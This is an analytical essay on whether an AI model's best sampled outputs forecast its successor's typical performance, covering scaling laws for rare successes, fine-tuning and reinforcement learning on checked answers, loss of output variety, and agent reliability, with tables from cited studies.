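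If the generational claim is right, a later model will solve all five problems in one attempt at the standard budget. Astra already solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so the other three are the main test. Astra's failures on the remaining 63 problems are less informative, because it made only 172 attempts at them, an average of fewer than three each. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Some failures may also have more to do with Lean than with mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

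The test will get harder to interpret as solutions appear. Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by people or AI by late October, and noted that no model it had tested had a published training cutoff later than June, before any of the solutions existed. For future models, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends. This is sensible for measuring new mathematical ability, but it would remove the problems that Astra sometimes solved. A clean test of the generational claim on problems 1, 548 and 571 therefore requires a model that is better than Astra but whose training data ends before anyone published Astra's proofs.

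## Why the best samples of one model become typical of the next, and when they do not

GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problem 548 in one of three attempts. A later model might solve it every time because it is larger, because its developer trained it on successful attempts at similar problems, or because its training data include Astra's published proof. Each of these can make an earlier model's best output typical of a later model, but they don't work equally well, and they stop working at different values of n.

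### Larger models and rare successes

A model's chance of writing a particular answer is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. Developers track −ln(probability) per token, which they call the *loss*, and its average falls smoothly as models grow. If it falls towards zero at the same rate for every token of a correct answer, a model with N parameters has a success rate of

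p = exp(−c N^(−α)),

where c and α are positive constants for the task. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, derived this law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses a very similar one, with the amount of training computation, C, in place of the number of parameters:

average of −ln(pass rate) over the problems = a C^(−b).

OpenAI used it to predict GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval from those of much smaller models. Hu and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't disclose its full method and conceded that some abilities remained unpredictable.

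Under this law, each time growth halves −ln p, the success rate p rises to its square root. A rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 100, then 1 in 10, then 32%, then 56%. Someone who runs each model a few times would see almost no successes at first, and then the ability would seem to appear suddenly, even though −ln p fell steadily throughout.

We can also calculate how much growth it takes for one attempt to match the old model's best of n. In the table, we assume the old model solves the task once in n attempts on average.

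| Best of | Old success rate, one attempt | Old success rate, n attempts | Halvings of −ln p needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 4.3 |

Going from the best of 100 to the best of 10,000 adds only one halving of −ln p, so if the law holds at such low rates, even very rare successes are worth a forecaster's attention. But a halving can require a much larger model. Branwen found that about one poem in 75 was good from the largest GPT-2, and about one in four from GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters. That reduced −ln p from 4.3 to 1.4. At this pace, one halving would take a model about 18 times as large. For typical output to match the best of 100, the model would have to be more than 10,000 times as large. The derivation doesn't strictly cover poems, because they have no single correct wording, and programs may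 improve faster. Still, when a rare success becomes typical within a year, size alone probably doesn't explain it.

The law is hard to test with ordinary evaluations, because a small model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually score zero. Hu and colleagues therefore devised *PassUntil*, which keeps sampling answers to a problem until r of them pass. If this takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped at a limit such as 100,000 samples. In a pilot with four small public models, most problems in two difficult tests had at least one correct answer among 10,000 samples.

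With r this small, the estimate is too high on average. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate averages about 4.7% for r = 1 and 1.9% for r = 2, because an early success raises it more than a late one lowers it. Dividing r − 1 by K − 1 would remove the bias when r is at least 2. The bias is proportionally larger for weaker models, so it makes improvement look slower than it is.

To test the law, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and general text. They fitted a separate curve to each problem, because easy problems reach 100% while hard ones are still near zero. For problems with too few successes to fit a curve, they used the model's loss on the correct answer. They then forecast the largest model's success rate from the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

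| Test | Training data | Forecast | Measured | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | Code and general text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract reports only the error of 0.05%, the best of these four forecasts. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so the experiment doesn't show that the law would hold across a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But it does show that success rates far below 1% can contain usable information about a larger model.

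Performance on some tasks improved faster than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which the prompt's examples follow an unusual pattern that the model has to continue. On five, improvement accelerated as the models grew. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 samples, which left gaps in the curves. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for one task, and that a fast-improving mechanism eventually overtakes a slower one. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results better, but they concede that this doesn't establish what happens inside the models.

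They also proved that tasks with several steps show the opposite effect. If each step follows the law, success on the whole task improves more slowly than the law predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits the rate of improvement. A forecast from small models can therefore be too low for one task and too high for another. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a finding that abilities which appear suddenly are harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

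### One round of sampling, checking and retraining

Instead of waiting for a larger model, developers can sample many answers from the current one, keep those that pass a check, and train the model to give them on the first attempt. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, ran one such round on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, using multiple-choice logic problems from the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark.

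The researchers first recorded the model's answer to each training problem with randomness switched off. They then sampled eight more answers to each and checked the chosen options against the answer key. The model solved some problems at once, never solved others, and failed 3,190 at first but solved them in at least one of the eight samples. They kept the shortest correct answer to each of these 3,190 problems. They fine-tuned the model on those answers, repeating each eight times, and tested its first answers to 1,367 other problems. For comparison, they trained copies of the model on different selections.

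| Answers used for training | Problems | Accuracy on the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.3% |
| Problems solved at once | 3,190 | 55.8% |
| Random mix of solved problems | 3,190 | 60.3% |
| Problems solved only by sampling | 3,190 | 62.6% |
| All solved problems | 9,429 | 65.9% |

Some of the kept answers were probably lucky guesses. With four options, eight random guesses include at least one right answer 90% of the time. But rewarding lucky guesses wouldn't by itself raise accuracy on new problems by 12 points.

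After this round, the model's first answer was about as good as the best of two to four answers from the original model, so training captured only part of what the original model could find in eight samples. Liu and colleagues report that the gain came from problems the first few samples had solved. Problems solved only by deeper search added no net gain, and accuracy fell when the model was trained on the key's answers to problems that search never solved. This suggests that one round can make fairly common successes typical but does little for very rare ones.

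The method also works only when sampling solves noticeably more problems than the model's first answers do. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, answered 68.5% of the test problems correctly before training, and sampling solved only about 2% more. After training, its accuracy was 68.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Reinforcement learning on checked answers* repeats this loop many times and updates the model after each batch. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to a problem, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of eight answers is correct, the average reward is 0.125, and the correct answer's reward is 2.6 standard deviations above it, so that answer strongly influences the update. If all eight are wrong, every reward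 equals the average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. Even after 100 such groups, there is a 45% chance of having no correct answer. Someone forecasting from best-of-n should therefore compare n with the number of attempts per problem that a developer can run during training. If n is much larger, training may never produce the correct answer that the forecast depends on.

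Later models can also make a carefully chosen prompt unnecessary. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested five kinds of prompt on older and newer models, using 218 Python tasks. Structured prompts, such as those with examples or requests for step-by-step reasoning, helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5 Turbo and sometimes made its results worse. Qwen2.5, however, still gained substantially from examples. If an old sample was good because of a carefully chosen prompt, the next model may match it with a plain one, but that depends on the model family.

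### Published samples in later training data

People publish their favourite model outputs on the web, and developers train later models on web text. Those models may therefore learn to imitate the earlier model's selected samples instead of its average ones. If so, the claim that the best samples predict later models' typical output is partly self-fulfilling, because publishing those samples helps make them typical.

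A model can improve when it is deliberately trained on another model's good samples, a method called *distillation*. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that distillation from a stronger model could enable a student model to solve problems it could not solve before. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on about 114,000 questions with answers by DeepSeek-R1, and the Qwen model's pass@1 on competition maths rose steadily during training.

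But these were large, purpose-built collections, and published favourites are scarce. A thousand poems of 200 tokens each are only one part in 50 million of a 10-trillion-token training set. The web also contains unselected machine text and critics' collections of failures. Frequent reposting would make a favourite more prominent, but GPT-2 tended to copy texts that were repeated often, so a later model that writes the unicorn story on its first attempt may simply have memorised it.

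The evidence that published samples make later models better at similar work is indirect. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the published samples and one without, and compare new pieces of the same kind from each. A published solution to a single problem can help a later model solve that problem without necessarily making it better at others.

### Can training go beyond the base model's best?

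Reinforcement learning clearly makes some successes more frequent. Researchers disagree about whether it also produces successes that the base model could never have sampled. If it doesn't, the base model's best-of-n score for a large n is an upper limit on what its successor can do.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, and gave both versions of each the same prompts and sampling settings. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. One trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points at one attempt but fell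 behind as the number of attempts grew.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school maths problems the models could solve. The base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They also checked how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already produce them.

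Their data also test the generational claim directly. For six training algorithms, they compared the trained model's pass@1 (its typical output) with the base model's pass@256 (its best of 256 samples). All six trained models fell well short. This suggests that a base model's best-of-n score overestimates its successor's typical output but is a reasonable upper limit on it, as long as the successor differs only by this kind of training.

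Liu, Diao and colleagues dispute the upper limit in *ProRL* (2025), claiming that prolonged reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the base model never samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that orders problems by difficulty. If these claims are right, the old model's best samples don't limit the new one, although they may still predict which abilities will become typical first.

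"Never samples" has to mean "didn't sample in the attempts made". A base model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 1.2%, at 95% confidence, so training may only have made a rare success common. For forecasting, whether the success was rare or impossible matters only if someone could have found it in advance. If finding it would have taken a million samples, nobody could have predicted it from the old model's best-of-256 score in either case.

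The loss of solutions at large k may also depend on what the training rewards. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training left pass@k stable or slightly higher. They then rewarded each group of k answers if at least one was correct. The average reward over all possible groups equals the pass@k estimate that OpenAI's researchers used for Codex. With one correct answer in eight and k = 4, half of the groups succeed. Each wrong answer belongs to 35 groups, and 15 of them also contain the correct answer, so training penalises an unsuccessful but different approach less harshly. This method raised pass@k without reducing pass@1, so developers may be able to preserve a model's rare successes.

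In another experiment, training closed little of the gap between a model's performance with one attempt and with many. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, used puzzles in which the solver must work out from people's statements who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, wrote eight answers to each training puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. The researchers then trained it to prefer the answers it had judged correct. This method used no answer key, unlike the training that Yue and colleagues studied. The researchers also applied the method to general mathematical problems and tested the resulting model on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems.

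| Training | Puzzles, one attempt | Puzzles, 32 attempts | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 93.8% |
| One round | 40.7% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 94.2% |
| Two rounds | 43.3% | 78.2% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Three rounds | 44.1% | 78.8% | 78.3% | 94.0% |

On the puzzles, three rounds closed only 28% of the original gap between one attempt and 32, mostly in the first round. On MATH500, they closed 14%. Checked answers helped more. With the answer key and two stages of training, from easier puzzles to harder ones, the model reached 53.3%. That closed 47% of the gap but was still far below the 78% forecast from the best of 32.

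The puzzle result is weak evidence about reasoning at 32 attempts, because the puzzles have few possible answers. Two people can be knights or knaves in four ways, and eight people in 256. Random guessing would solve about 7% of the test puzzles in one attempt but about 60% in 32. The steady 78% may therefore partly reflect guessing, which training on reasoning probably wouldn't change. Guessing is less of a concern for the MATH500 scores, but at 94% they leave little room for improvement.

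### Loss of variety

Fine-tuning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k, even on the same test. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, another small Google model, on worked solutions to school maths problems and tested it at several points during training. Its pass@1 kept rising, but its pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and found that, as training continued, the model gave fewer different answers and used fewer different sequences of calculations, until most of its solutions to a problem were nearly the same.

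When a model repeats one approach, it tends to solve a problem on every attempt or on none. Suppose the original model has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so that it solves about 99% of problems within ten attempts. If fine-tuning leaves it solving half of the problems every time and the other half never, its typical output improves, with pass@1 rising from 40% to 50%. But its pass@10 falls from 99% to 50%, so it now fails about half of the problems that the original model could solve within ten attempts.

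Dang and colleagues also analysed a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which several strategies work equally well and one fails. They proved that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training eventually settles on one of the good strategies. Whichever succeeds early becomes more likely, so the model samples it more often and training reinforces it further. With the penalty, the good strategies keep their original proportions, so training doesn't restore variety the model had already lost.

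The loss isn't inevitable. When Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late version of the fine-tuned model, the averaged model largely recovered the early version's pass@k and kept or improved the late version's pass@1. In the experiment with DeepSeek-R1's answers, pass@k didn't fall, but its growth slowed while pass@1 kept rising.

These experiments concern mathematics, where a model loses little by always using the same valid method. In poetry and fiction, a curator may want variety for its own sake. Suppose that post-training raises the average quality of a model's poems by one standard deviation but halves the spread. With the old model's average set to zero and its standard deviation to one, the scores are as follows:

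| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical poem | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best of 10 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Best of 100 | 2.51 | 2.25 |

The new model writes better poems on average, and its best poem out of ten is also better. But its best poem out of a hundred is worse than the old model's, and its typical poem falls much further short of that standard. A reader who tries each model a few times will see only improvement, while a curator who reads hundreds of poems may reasonably complain that the older model was better.

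The people whose preferences guide post-training may also have different tastes from the curator. Suppose training raises the typical poem by 1.54 standard deviations in their ratings, as much as picking the best of ten old poems would. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with the curator's, the typical poem will rise by only about 0.46 standard deviations in the curator's ratings, less than if the curator had picked the better of two old poems. This could explain why blind tests have found that lay readers like today's typical poems, even though these don't resemble the samples that an enthusiast chose in 2020.

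### Accuracy and consistency

On a pass-or-fail task, success is typical once a model succeeds more than half the time, but many users need a higher success rate. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of completing it five times in a row, although it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured such differences in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model tried each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the developer allowed this. The researchers also reworded the instructions, introduced technical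 faults and asked the models how confident they were.

Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a score that combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of the models' stated confidence. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, but many models were still sensitive to rewording. All the models often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on another.

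The researchers measure the consistency of results on a task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over tasks. A model that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. If p rises from 5% to 50% and then to 95%, the score falls from 0.81 to 0 and returns to 0.81. A task that is changing from a rare success into a dependable one therefore has to pass through a period of low consistency. This may be part of the reason why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their results vary more.

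With only five runs, the measure is also imprecise. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. An earlier version of the paper gave different consistency figures because of a calculation error, which has since been corrected. The study covered only two benchmarks and used one set of supporting software for each.

In METR's data, by contrast, repeated runs agreed 83% of the time. METR's tasks range from a few seconds of human work to many hours, so many are probably so easy or so hard for a given model that repeated runs are likely to agree. Inconsistency matters most for tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where a demonstrator is also most likely to find an impressive sample. If an old model completed such a task once in ten attempts and its successor completes it six times in ten, success has become typical, but the successor will still complete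 the task five times in a row only 8% of the time.

### When to distrust a best-of-n forecast

One model's best samples are more likely to become typical of its successor if the successor's training rewards what the selector rewarded. When a test suite picks the best program, developers can use similar tests in training. When one person picks a poem for its wit, there may be no such signal to train on, and the next model may improve in another direction. The prediction is even less reliable when the successor has a different purpose. If a company turns a general model into a customer-service assistant, the general model's best fiction is weak evidence of how the assistant will write fiction.

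The forecast also depends on which old model supplied the samples. A post-trained model whose samples vary little may fail 100 times on a problem that its base model solves once in 50 attempts. If the next model starts from the same base, a forecast from the post-trained version will be too pessimistic. For multiple-choice questions and small puzzles, the forecaster should first work out how often random guesses would succeed in n attempts, because there is no reason to expect later training to turn those guesses into dependable answers.

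Even when training will reward the right thing, one best-of-n score isn't enough to forecast how the next model will do. Suppose two old models each solve 60% of a set of tasks when given 100 attempts at each task. Model A succeeds on 20% of its attempts at 60% of the tasks and can't do the rest. Model B succeeds on about 0.9% of its attempts at every task. If both improve according to the scaling law, their successors will score very differently.

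| | One attempt now | After one halving of −ln p | After four halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 27% | 54% |
| Model B | 0.9% | 10% | 75% |

Soon after the forecast, A's successor is far ahead, because A's successes were already common. Later, B's successor overtakes it, because A's successor can't exceed 60% without learning something A never did. The shared score of 60% therefore overestimates both successors in the short run and underestimates B's in the long run. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster needs the old model's success rate on each task, including tasks where nobody found a sample worth showing.
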